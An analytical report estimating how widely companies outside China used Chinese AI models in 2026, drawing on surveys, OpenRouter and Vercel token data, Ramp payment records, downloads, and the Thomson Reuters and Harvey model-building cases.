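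In March 2026, 34.5% of the 10,312 Japanese businesses that gave valid answers to a survey by the research firm Teikoku Databank used generative AI, according to Kyodo News' *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Even if all of those users had chosen a Chinese model, the share among Japanese businesses as a whole would have been below 50%. Among firms with more than 1,000 employees, 63.6% used generative AI, so nearly four in five of those users would have needed a Chinese model for the share to reach 50%.

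### India and China

The strongest support for the forecast comes from India. Activate Signal's *How India's Top CTOs Are Using AI*, a newsletter article from early 2026, reports a survey of senior technology leaders at 77 prominent Indian technology companies. Nearly half of the respondents were chief technology officers, and the median company had between 500 and 2,000 employees. Of the 77 companies, 48% (about 37) used Chinese open-weight models. The share was 66% at companies with 2,000 or more employees and 71% at "deeptech" companies, which often build AI systems themselves.

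The companies used three model vendors on average, and 44% used OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once. Chinese models supplemented these vendors' models, which is consistent with Gartner's advice to keep a variety of models. Activate Signal attributes the higher share at larger companies to their wider mix of teams and uses, and interprets the 66% as a sign of how widely they experiment.

An earlier Activate Signal survey, in February, found that only 3% of 244 founders and developers used Chinese open-weight models. The jump from 3% to 48% is not a measure of growth, because the February respondents probably named only their main model. The shares for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Chinese models in that survey add up to 91%. A company that used OpenAI for most things and Qwen for one would have counted as an OpenAI user in February and as a user of both in the later survey.

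Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Asking companies which model they mainly use will give a low figure for Chinese models as long as companies treat them as extras. Asking for all the models they use fits Gartner's wording much better.

Indian consumers have quite different habits from these companies. S&P Global (2026) surveyed online adults in China, India and South Korea and found that ChatGPT and Gemini were the top two AI tools in India and South Korea. Indian companies apparently run Chinese models inside their own products and systems, where only technical staff would know about them.

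In China, 89% of respondents to the same survey used generative AI, and they were most likely to use DeepSeek and Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. These figures describe individuals, but Chinese companies have further reasons to choose domestic models. CUHK Business School describes research showing that firms that avoided foreign AI and preferred domestic AI often used data-related terms in their annual reports. Chinese data rules make it risky for such firms to send data to a foreign developer's servers. Most Chinese companies that use AI probably use a Chinese model.

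### The survey behind the 82%

Gizmochina, a technology news site, reports a much higher figure: 82% of users would adopt Chinese models if these ran outside China. It credits "a recent global survey" that it doesn't name. The source is probably the *AI Adoption Survey* (2025) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. The survey covered 1,036 AI users in the first half of 2025, of whom 574 answered the question "Would you be willing to use LLMs from Chinese AI labs?"

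Fifty-five percent were willing to use the models only if they ran outside China. The 82% probably also includes people who would accept them on any servers, which would put that group at about 27%. This fits the regional results in *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* (Jiang, 2025), which reports that 71% of American and 87% of EU respondents were willing, more than half of them only if the models were hosted outside China.

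If this is the right survey, the 82% fairly describes its respondents' answers, but they were an unusual group. Artificial Analysis runs surveys on its own website, which attracts people who compare models for work or as a hobby. The largest group, 450 people, had engineering or technical jobs. When asked about the size of their employer, 335 chose the category for individuals, so about a third of the sample didn't answer on behalf of an organisation.

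Expressing willingness in a survey is also much easier than using a Chinese model, which requires a task for it, a reason to prefer it to the model already in place, and usually approval from the people responsible for security and legal risk. In the same survey, 53% of respondents were using or considering DeepSeek, and 25% Qwen. Both figures are far below the 82% who expressed willingness, even though they include respondents who were only considering the models.

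A share of people also can't be converted into a share of companies, because a single engineer can bring in a Chinese model that everyone else at the company would refuse, or a single security officer can block one that everyone else would accept. The 82% mainly suggests that dislike of Chinese models was not the main obstacle among technical people in 2025, provided they could choose where the models ran.

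### How far to trust the answers

Investors paid for several of these surveys, and the results look suspiciously favorable to the companies they invested in. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on models and OpenAI 27%. Around two months later, Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share at about 56%. Both firms disclose their investments, and the difference may come from their samples, because Andreessen Horowitz looked only at very large companies and excluded AI coding start-ups, and Anthropic is strongest in coding. Still, the two estimates of OpenAI's share differ by a factor of two, so an estimate of 1% for all Chinese models could easily be off by as much.

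It's harder to say which way Menlo's interests would bias the 1% figure. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, but also in OpenRouter, a gateway that carries a lot of traffic to them.

Embedded use is a bigger problem, and it leads every survey to undercount the use of Chinese models. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought ready-made products for 76% of their AI uses and built the rest. Wang and colleagues found that 65% of the multinationals preferred established suppliers' products when these were available. Managers would therefore have to ask suppliers which models are in most of the AI their company uses, so these surveys measure only the use that managers know about.

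Some managers may know that their company uses a Chinese model but prefer not to say so. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which many respondents thought China was ahead in AI but Chinese models did poorly on trust. A manager at a bank or a defence supplier has an obvious reason not to disclose using one, especially to an industry association over the phone. There is no direct evidence of how common this is. Researchers could find out by giving half of the companies a list of four AI products and the other half the same list plus DeepSeek, and asking only how many of the products each company uses. The difference between the two averages would be the share of companies using DeepSeek, and no manager would have to say which products their company uses.

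Unrepresentative samples, by contrast, tend to make Chinese models look more widely used than they are. The Indian survey covers volunteers from technology companies that already use AI. Andreessen Horowitz warns that its sample may contain too many companies that are advanced in AI. Apart from the Japanese survey, only Bitkom's was designed to represent ordinary companies, and it found by far the lowest use of Chinese models. Its sample is probably part of the reason, although German companies may also be more cautious than those in most countries.

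### The range the surveys support

A reasonable estimate for known use of Chinese models in mid-2026 is 3% to 20% of larger companies outside China that use AI. The low end is the German result. The high end comes from Menlo's figure of 1% of AI work, assuming that companies with a Chinese model gave it 5% of their AI work. Two records of actual use fall within this range, although both include open models from other countries. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that about one in eight enterprise customers of Vercel's gateway ran an open-weight model in production in June. Nolan reports that in July, 6.1% of AI-buying businesses in Ramp's payment data paid for a platform that serves such models. The best single guess seems to be about 10%.

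Technology companies are well above this, at perhaps 20% to 50%. Ordinary companies of all sizes are well below it, and in Germany the share is about 1%. The estimates rely heavily on the United States, Germany and India. Results from these countries differ so much that they are a poor guide to South-East Asia, the Gulf, Africa or Latin America, though companies there might resemble the Indian ones if price matters most to them. Including mainland China would raise the total. If Chinese companies made up a tenth of the count and all had a Chinese model, a share of 10% elsewhere would mean 19% worldwide.

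If the share rises from 5% at the end of 2025 to 50% at the end of 2027, with the odds growing at a constant rate, it should have been about 10% in mid-2026. The best estimate matches that, but the range around it is too wide to show much about whether adoption is on track. If the true share was 20%, the odds have to grow fourfold in the remaining eighteen months, which is slower than the recent spread of AI agents. If it was 3%, they have to grow 32-fold.

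## What usage and spending records show

Gateways and payment companies record what their customers did, whereas surveys depend on what managers know and are willing to say. On the gateway OpenRouter, American companies sent about 58% of their tokens to Chinese models in July 2026. In the same month, 6.1% of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's payment data paid for a platform that offers such models. The figures are compatible because OpenRouter's is a share of tokens, while Ramp's is a share of businesses, similar to what Gartner forecast.

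### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter offers hundreds of models and ranks them each week by the tokens they process. Journalists often use the rankings to compare China with the United States.

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that surveyed the multinationals. They saw no prompts or answers, but for each request they had the time, the model, the company running it, and the number of tokens sent and received. They located customers by billing address and counted a model as Chinese if an organisation in China, Hong Kong or Taiwan had developed it.

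Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13.0% over the year. Use stayed high after the weeks when new models came out, which Aubakirova and colleagues take as a sign that customers had put the models into production. That is plausible, but a few customers running large automated jobs would produce the same pattern.

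The OpenRouter data is a weak guide to enterprise use, because billing addresses don't show whether a customer is a bank or a hobbyist, and one of the most popular uses was creative roleplay, in which people act out stories with a chatbot. OpenRouter found this by using software to sort about 0.25% of prompts by subject, all from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The country labels are also uncertain for models built from other models. TNG, a German firm that builds models from DeepSeek's weights, was among the ten largest open-weight developers in the study. If the study labelled TNG's models German, its figure for the Chinese share is slightly too low.

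Figures for American companies alone show a much steeper rise in 2026. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports that these companies sent 4.5% of their tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025. The share averaged 11% over the twelve months before the recent surge. It was above 30% every week from 8 February 2026 to early July, with a peak of 46%.

*接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* ("Nearly 60%, triple the start of the year"), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports a higher share than CNBC, at about 58% in July after briefly reaching 63% in the first week of the month. CNBC's data may have stopped before July, or the two outlets may have defined an American company differently. Wallstreetcn also reports that the share had tripled since mid-January, so it must have been about 19% then.

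Gartner expects the share of companies using Chinese AI models to rise from 5% to 50% in two years. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of the tokens used by American companies rose from 4.5% to 58% in little more than a year. The similarity is probably a coincidence, but it makes the two measures easy to confuse.

Worldwide, Chinese models have led American ones in OpenRouter's rankings every week since late April. The lead had lasted 24 weeks by 11 October, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026), and 31 weeks by 29 November, according to 刘's *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* ("DeepSeek breaks record: weekly use of Chinese models is nine times that of foreign ones") (2026).

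The table below adds four earlier weeks, with all figures in trillions of tokens. The August count comes from Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) and the September count from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The October count comes from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), and the count for the week to 22 November from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

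| Week in 2026 | Leading Chinese models | Leading American models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 August | 34.3 | 9.2 | Not reported |
| 7–13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 |
| 5–11 October | 86.7 | 19.0 | 172 |
| 16–22 November | 111.2 | 19.2 | 210 |
| 23–29 November | 165.9 | 18.3 | 252 |

The ratio of nine to one in the last row is misleading, because 刘 counts only the ten most-used models, seven of them Chinese and three American. Another 68 trillion tokens, 27% of the total, went to lower-ranked models, which 刘 doesn't break down by country. If those models were all American, the Chinese lead would be less than two to one. The Chinese share of all tokens that week was therefore between 66% and 93%.

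A count of leading models can also understate the Chinese share. In the week of 1 December 2025, none of the nine models that OpenRouter listed was Chinese, so the same method would have put the Chinese share at zero. Yet Aubakirova and colleagues had found strong growth in the use of Chinese models during the preceding months. That use was spread over several models, none of them used enough to make the list.

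By late November 2026, use was far more concentrated. A single DeepSeek model processed 100 trillion tokens in one week, nearly 40% of OpenRouter's total and about as many as in the whole data set behind *State of AI*. The platform's weekly volume had grown about 40-fold in a year. The number of companies using it is very unlikely to have grown that much, so most of the increase probably came from customers each sending many more tokens.

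Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's figures leave out requests sent through developers' own APIs or cloud platforms, models on companies' own servers, and consumer apps. A corporation that buys ChatGPT from OpenAI and Claude through Amazon doesn't appear in them. This probably makes Chinese models look more popular than they are, because the main reason to use a gateway like OpenRouter is to choose among many models, and companies content with one American supplier have less need to do that.

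### Why token share is not company share

Token share gives each company a weight in proportion to how much it uses AI. If company i sends a share sᵢ of all tokens, and a fraction fᵢ of its own tokens goes to Chinese models, then

Chinese share of tokens = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ.

The company share is the number of companies with f above zero, divided by n. Each of these companies counts equally, regardless of its size or the size of f.

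Suppose that five of 100 companies send 80% of all tokens, and half of those tokens go to Chinese models. The other 95 companies use only American models. Chinese models then handle 40% of all tokens (half of 80%), though only 5% of companies use them. A gateway serving these 100 companies could report that 40% share in a year when Gartner's measure had not changed from its 2025 baseline.

Chinese models can also have a very small share of tokens even when most companies use them. Suppose the same five heavy users use only American models, while 60 of the other 95 companies each send 5% of their tokens to a Chinese one. Those 95 companies account for 20% of all tokens. If each of them uses the same number of tokens, the Chinese share of tokens is 20% × 60/95 × 5%, or about 0.6%. The company share is 60%, which is ten percentage points more than the forecast requires.

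Real spending is at least as uneven as in these examples. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in July the median American business in its data spent $11.95 per employee on AI. In the top 1%, the median was $7,400, about 600 times as much. Token shares could shift by many points if a few of those heavy spenders switched suppliers, yet thousands of ordinary companies could add a Chinese model without visibly changing those shares.

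A high token share is still weak evidence for the forecast. It shows that some companies found Chinese models good enough for large amounts of work, and others may follow them. It also means the software and hosting needed to use the models already exist. But it shows almost nothing about how many companies have followed so far.

### Tokens and money on Vercel's gateway

Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and apps, runs a gateway for the AI features in them and publishes a monthly index of its traffic. The gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, far fewer than OpenRouter, but the index has the advantage of covering applications in live use and reporting spending as well as tokens.

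Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models had 29% of tokens in June, up from 11% in April, but just under 4% of spending. DeepSeek alone had 22.6% of tokens that month, while Anthropic had 32% of tokens and 61% of spending.

MarketScale's *Chinese AI models now handle nearly a third of enterprise tokens* (2026) describes the whole 29% as Chinese, and Vercel's notes on its method show that this is correct. Although American companies publish open-weight models too, Vercel counts only four developers for this figure, all of them Chinese. These are DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which serve their own models on the gateway. The true Chinese share must be higher, because the count leaves out Alibaba's Qwen and copies of DeepSeek and Kimi run by other hosts. But MarketScale's headline wrongly treats the customers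 of one gateway as enterprises in general.

Vercel classifies this traffic by who served the model, so the 29% consists of requests that the Chinese developers received and handled themselves. Many of Vercel's customers evidently accept the most direct of the four routes for at least some of their work.

The shares of tokens and spending together give the relative price of a token. If open-weight models have a share s of tokens and a share m of spending, the average price of their tokens, relative to all other tokens, is

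(m / s) ÷ ((1 − m) / (1 − s)).

For June this is (4/29) ÷ (96/71), or 0.10, so an open-weight token cost about a tenth as much as other tokens on average. Vercel values the tokens at list prices, so discounts could change the ratio. The tokens were also used for different kinds of work. Customers gave Anthropic at least 72% of their spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation, where mistakes are expensive. A company that sends simple jobs to DeepSeek would pay less per token even if every developer charged the same for the same job.

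The price gap between open-weight and other models narrowed in July. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts open-weight models at 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending, which means they cost about a sixth as much per token as other models. Nearly all of the extra spending on open-weight models went to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Customers apparently chose Chinese models for some demanding work as well as for cheap bulk jobs. DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from less than 1% in April to a quarter in July, while Google's fell from nearly 40% to 11%.

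DeepSeek gained most in consumer applications, such as personal assistants. Vercel's data includes the company that builds such an assistant but not the people and businesses that use it. If another company gives the assistant to its staff, that is embedded use, but Vercel's figures still show only one customer.

One in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June. This is Vercel's only figure that counts companies. It covers all open-weight models regardless of who serves them, including Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so the share of these customers running a Chinese open-weight model was at most about 12% and probably a little lower. In the same month, at least 29% of tokens went to Chinese models. The token figure also covers small developers, so the two groups of customers differ, but the first worked example would lead one to expect this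 gap.

According to the first edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, only about one in eight enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production. That share is disappointing for the forecast because these companies face almost no technical obstacle. They can switch models on the gateway by changing one line of code, and high-volume workloads already used more than 30 different models on average. Some of the other customers had surely tried an open-weight model, so counting trials would give a higher figure. Vercel's July data shows a further rise in tokens but has no new count of companies.

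The number of companies using Chinese models can rise quickly after a good one comes out. Harpreet Arora, a Vercel executive, told CNBC that in the first full week after Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, the model's daily token use grew about 27-fold and its number of customers about 80-fold. Average use per customer must therefore have fallen by about two-thirds. Many new customers were trying the model lightly, and if Gartner's measure counts trials, this kind of use would raise it most.

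In video, which also counts towards the forecast, Chinese developers lead in spending too. They received about 70% of what Vercel's customers spent on video in July, most of it for ByteDance's Seedance. However, OpenAI and Google models generated 92% of images in June, and no other model family generated more than 5%. A marketing department that makes short advertisements is therefore much more likely to adopt a Chinese model through this gateway than one that only needs pictures.

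### Businesses in Ramp's payment data

Ramp's records come closest to measuring what Gartner forecast because they count businesses. Ramp can't see which Chinese models its customers use, so it uses payments to model-serving platforms as a proxy. These platforms sell the two things that, according to Ramp (2026), a company needs to put an open-weight model into a product: somewhere to run the model and a way for the company's other software to call it.

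In January 2026, 4.5% of the businesses that bought AI paid for a platform that offers hundreds of models. The share was 5.8% in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), and 6.1% in July. Ramp calls this an "imperfect proxy" for the use of open-weight and Chinese models. It could overstate or understate the use of Chinese models, and the errors don't necessarily cancel out. The share includes platform customers who may use only American or French models, but it leaves out businesses that run Qwen through an ordinary Amazon or Microsoft account, pay DeepSeek directly, or use a Chinese model inside another product.

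Anthropic and OpenAI are far ahead of the platforms in the same data. In July, 43.5% of businesses in Ramp's index paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. The platforms' 6.1% is a share of only the businesses that buy AI, so comparing it directly with these figures overstates the platforms' reach. If about 56% of businesses bought AI, as in Ramp's September figures, the platforms reached about 3.4% of all businesses, and Anthropic had about 13 times as many business customers as all the platforms together.

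In June, the platforms' customers spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median AI-buying business. Almost all of them (96.4%) also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They added the platforms to the AI services they already used, as Gartner advises companies to do, and under Gartner's wording each would count toward the forecast if it used a Chinese model there even once. But most businesses don't routinely add models this way, and Ramp found that businesses buying AI for the first time still chose American developers.

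Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concludes that Chinese models are rather unlikely to be widely used by American businesses. The growth rate supports his conclusion. Between January and July, the odds that an AI-buying business paid for a platform grew 1.38-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, well short of the 4.4-fold that Gartner's forecast requires. At that rate, the share paying for one would be about 14% at the end of 2027. For the forecast to come true in the United States, the other routes would have to bring in several times as many companies as the platforms, even if every platform customer used a Chinese model.

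Suppliers' revenue gives a rough idea of how spending divides among the routes. DeepSeek took in $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report in The Information that Nolan summarises. That was about ten times its revenue for the whole of 2025, but at the same pace it would reach $121 million for the year, or 0.2% of the $64 billion that Gartner expects customers to spend on models and platforms. Fireworks AI, a Californian platform that runs Chinese open-weight models for large companies, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, an investor told Yicai Global. Fireworks serves other models too, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, American hosts may well earn more from Chinese models than DeepSeek does, and the developers' own accounts leave out a large part of the models' use abroad.

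### Downloads and models on companies' own servers

Download counts cover some of the use that gateways and payment records miss. *The ATOM Report* (2026) adds up downloads of open models by their developers' region from November 2023 onwards. Chinese models had overtaken American ones by August 2025, and by March 2026 they led by more than 400 million downloads.

Most of these downloads can't represent separate companies, since there are nowhere near 400 million organisations that Gartner would call enterprises. A company's servers may download the same model each time they start, and a software test may download it every night. Students, researchers and companies inside China download models as well. The total is also cumulative, so it still includes a company that tried Qwen in 2024 and deleted it the next day. The lead does show that developers who want an open model now often start with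 a Chinese one, which makes these models more likely to end up in other companies' products.

A count of organisations would be more useful than a count of downloads. Scarf's *Ollama Ahead of Azure?* introduces an index that ranks AI developers and platforms by how many distinct organisations download software packages connected with them, so repeated downloads by the same organisation don't affect the ranking. But a package isn't the model itself, and Scarf's announcement gives no figure for Chinese models as a group. Such a figure, published with the total number of organisations Scarf observes, would be among the better public checks on Gartner's forecast.

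When a company runs a Chinese model on its own servers, that use may not appear in any of these records. Ramp may see that the company bought or rented chips, but not which model runs on them. If an engineer downloads the weights once and copies them to a thousand machines, the download count rises by one. The unrecorded use could amount to a large number of tokens, because the companies that use models most have the most to gain from avoiding per-token charges. Banks and hospitals that can't send confidential data to outsiders have another reason to run models themselves.

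Self-hosting is less likely to explain why many companies would be missing from these records, because it takes chips and skilled staff that most businesses lack, and many of those that have both probably use a gateway or platform too. Embedded use could leave out far more companies. If a software supplier with 10,000 business customers builds a Chinese model into its product, OpenRouter, Vercel and Ramp can each record at most one new user of that model, while Gartner's count could rise by up to 10,001.

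## Companies that have said they build on Chinese models

In August 2026, two suppliers of AI for lawyers announced within days of each other that they had built their own models by further training Chinese ones. Thomson Reuters started from Alibaba's Qwen, and Harvey from Moonshot's Kimi K3. Both have published much more detail about their methods and results than a survey or token count could provide.

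### Thomson Reuters and Qwen

Thomson Reuters, based in Toronto, owns the Reuters news agency and sells databases and software to lawyers, accountants and tax advisers. It will first use its new model, Thomson, to review large numbers of documents in CoCounsel Legal, its AI assistant for lawyers. Nolan reports that the company previously used Claude for this.

Thomson Reuters (2026) credited "a strong open-source foundation" in its launch announcement but did not name it. Joel Hron, its chief technology officer, told Business Insider that the foundation was Qwen, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. The technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, gives the version as Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters.

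Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen in four stages. Working with Imperial College London, it first trained the model to follow a published set of principles and to be politically neutral, which produced an intermediate model called Snowdon. It then trained Snowdon on about 200 billion tokens of text. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that about a third of this text was Thomson Reuters' own material, such as case law, contracts and news. In the third stage, the model learned from pairs of answers, one better than the other. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tried a task many times and training favoured the attempts that scored well for thorough research and accurate citations.

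Chen and colleagues estimate that the final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, legal experts and earlier experiments. The technical team had at most three dozen people and never had more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Leading American developers spend vastly more, but $40 million is far more than an ordinary company would pay for a model of its own. Most companies could get Thomson only by buying a product that contains it.

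The technical report compares Thomson with its base model and its rivals on the same tests. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document processing | 74.1 | 79.7 | 78.9 |
| Legal tests, average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| All tests, average | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |

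The extra training clearly improved Qwen for legal work but made it somewhat worse at coding. Thomson beat Claude Opus 4.8 by less than a point in document processing, so quality alone was a weak reason to replace Claude. Hron gave cost as one of the main reasons, and compared using another company's model to renting a house instead of buying one. Thomson Reuters says the model runs at "a fraction of the cost" of comparable ones, but its announcement gives no figure for the saving.

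GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model with no legal training, averaged 78.1 on the legal tests, only 0.3 points behind Thomson, but trailed by 3.2 points in document processing. Months of work on an older model can therefore lose much of its value when a better open model comes out. Thomson Reuters seems to have planned for this. Kardos-Nyheim (2026) writes in *How we built Thomson* that the company has changed the underlying model many times and will keep doing so, and Hron told Business Insider that it isn't necessarily tied to Qwen. If a later version of Thomson were built on an American model, Thomson Reuters could drop out of Gartner's count.

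Other published results are weaker evidence about the model itself. Kardos-Nyheim reports that 83% of the claims in Thomson's research reports were supported by their cited sources, compared with 65% and 68% for two leading models. However, Thomson searched the company's own legal databases, while its rivals searched the open web. Chen and colleagues had experts compare more than 3,000 conversations blind, and the experts preferred Thomson to five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Thomson again had the better databases. Its lead was clear on legal questions and much smaller on general ones, which suggests that the databases accounted for a good part of it.

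Thomson Reuters has added a Chinese model for one high-volume job, but The Next Web reports that its CoCounsel assistant still relies mostly on Claude, an American model. Gartner advises companies to divide work between models in this way.

### Harvey and Kimi K3

Harvey, an American start-up backed by OpenAI, sells AI to law firms. For years it sent its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Its own model, Tenet, is a version of Kimi K3 that Harvey trained with the hosting platform Fireworks AI.

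Harvey wrote about 1,750 practice tasks, each with a short request like one from a law firm partner, a file of documents, and a marking checklist. The model searched the documents and wrote a memo or contract, which another Kimi model marked. Training favoured attempts that earned higher marks than others at the same task, as well as shorter attempts, to save tokens. The work took two months on about 150 Nvidia chips, and Harvey says it used no customer data.

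Harvey trained a small correction to K3 instead of rewriting all of its weights. This method is called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Harvey set r to 64. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 0.5 million, or 3% as many.

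Thomson Reuters, by contrast, updated all of Qwen's weights. Chen and colleagues argue that after a few more rounds of such training, it will hardly matter which open model a developer started from. That argument is much weaker for Tenet, which is K3 with a correction added. If Gartner counts any derivative models as Chinese, it should count Tenet.

The main test was Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark, or LAB, in which a model passes a task only if its work meets every item on the checklist. Fireworks AI's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* gives pass rates of 10.8% for K3 and 19.7% for Tenet, at costs of $5.62 and $5.92 per task. Dividing cost by pass rate gives the cost of each task passed:

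K3: 5.62 / 0.108 ≈ $52

Tenet: 5.92 / 0.197 ≈ $30.

The training therefore cut the cost of a fully correct piece of work by about 40%. Tenet still failed four out of five tasks by this strict standard, so a lawyer would have to check everything it wrote.

Part of Tenet's apparent lead on another test came from the way Harvey ran it. On corporate law tasks written by the company Mercor, Tenet scored 74.0%, compared with the 58.8% Mercor had published for K3. When Harvey ran K3 in the same setup as Tenet, K3 scored 67.5%. The setup therefore explains 8.7 points of the difference, and the training explains 6.5.

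LAB scores depend on the setup too. Moonshot AI reports that K3 passed 26.7% of tasks when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran a version of LAB. That is well over twice the pass rate Harvey used for K3, and higher than Tenet's. Tenet nearly doubled K3's pass rate in Harvey's comparison, so the improvement is probably real, but Tenet's score can't be compared with results from other setups.

Harvey has also trained models from two of the other main Chinese developers. It adapted GLM-5.2 to extract information from thousands of documents at a time, and found that the adapted model gave better answers than the strongest rival at about a tenth of the cost. It trained another version of GLM-5.2 to check documents before company mergers, and a small Qwen model to search a law firm's past work.

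In August, Harvey called Tenet a research preview and described moving from research to production as a next step. The Next Web went further than Harvey's account, saying that the Chinese weights already underlie confidential client work.

### Cursor, Airbnb, Lindy and WPIC

The evidence for some other cases is much weaker. Yicai Global's *China's Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises* (2026) is an opinion piece by Jacob Cooke, who runs WPIC, a firm that helps consumer brands sell in Asia. Cooke writes that the programming assistant Cursor built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, that Airbnb "leans on Qwen", and that Lindy, an AI software company, switched from Anthropic to DeepSeek in June 2026. He gives no results for any of them. The Next Web reports that the American senator Tom Cotton has raised concerns about Chinese models at Airbnb and Cursor, which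 supports two of the three cases. Lindy's case is unusual because Cooke says the company switched models, whereas Thomson Reuters kept Claude for most of its work.

Cooke's firm, WPIC, runs online stores, warehouses and marketing for its clients. It downloaded Qwen and Kimi, trained them on 15 years of data about Chinese online shopping, and runs them on its own servers. The models now help with logistics, advertising and sales analysis. Cooke calls the efficiency gains significant but doesn't give a number. WPIC has several hundred staff in China, so it isn't typical of companies elsewhere.

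An investor told Yicai Global that Genspark, which sells AI agents, is also building its own models on Chinese ones. She believes larger companies are less willing to depend on someone else's model. She may be right, but both of her examples are AI companies, which have much more reason to own a model than a supermarket chain does, because the model is a large part of their product.

These cases show that a company with skilled staff can use a Chinese model for demanding professional work and get results close to Claude's. They are weak evidence of how common this is, because most of the companies are American and most sell software or information. Thomson Reuters is a large company from outside the United States, but the cases include no foreign banks, manufacturers or retailers, which would be better evidence for a worldwide forecast. Companies also choose what to announce, and those that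 try a Chinese model and give up on it have little reason to say so.

### A law firm that buys Harvey

Suppose Harvey puts Tenet into its product, and a lawyer at a subscribing firm asks Harvey to review a set of contracts. The contracts go to Harvey and then to the servers that run Tenet. Those servers might belong to Fireworks, since it can host the models that customers train on its platform.

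On a strict reading of Gartner's forecast, a company counts only if it chose a Chinese model itself, so Harvey counts but the law firm that chose Harvey does not. On a broad reading, a company counts if a Chinese model does any of its work, which includes the law firm once Tenet handles its first request. If Harvey has N customers and a fraction u of them use a feature that runs on Tenet, the strict reading adds one company to the total and the broad reading adds 1 + uN.

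Thomson Reuters' *Why we built Thomson LLM* puts the number of professionals who use CoCounsel at more than one million. The DeepLearning.AI article calls them customers, but they are individual users. If each customer organisation has 20 users on average, there are about 50,000 organisations. Thomson is the default model for document review, but a customer's administrators can select a different one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026). If a fifth of the organisations used document review and 90% of those kept the default, the broad reading would add about 9,000 companies, while the strict reading would add only Thomson Reuters.

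All three assumptions are guesses, and many of the 9,000 would be law firms too small for Gartner to count. Even if all of them qualified, they would raise the share by only 3 percentage points, given a worldwide count of 300,000 companies. Specialist products like these can't bring the share to half alone, which would take a Chinese model inside something that nearly every large company buys, such as office software or a customer service system.

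A law firm can learn from Harvey's announcement that Tenet is based on K3, but Thomson Reuters did not disclose in its launch announcement that Thomson is based on Qwen. More companies could also come between the Chinese developer and the final customer. Hron is "very open" to licensing Thomson to other organisations, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters launches Thomson, its own proprietary LLM* (2026). An accounting firm might then buy tax software from a company that licensed Thomson from Thomson Reuters, which had made it from Alibaba's model.

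Even on a broad reading, a bank should not count as a user of Chinese AI merely because the law firm it hires used K3 in preparing its advice.

### The hosts and Moonshot's deal with Amazon

K3 is too large for most companies to run themselves. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Google Cloud describes serving a model of that size as "an operational challenge". Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. A company that wants K3 but doesn't want to send its data to Moonshot will usually need another company to host it.

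The large American cloud companies were offering Chinese models well before K3. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba in February. Microsoft added Kimi K2.6 to its Foundry platform in April, according to Savage's *Introducing Kimi K2.6 in Microsoft Foundry* (2026). K3 reached Foundry's customers in July through Fireworks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Fireworks also helped Harvey train a version of K3.

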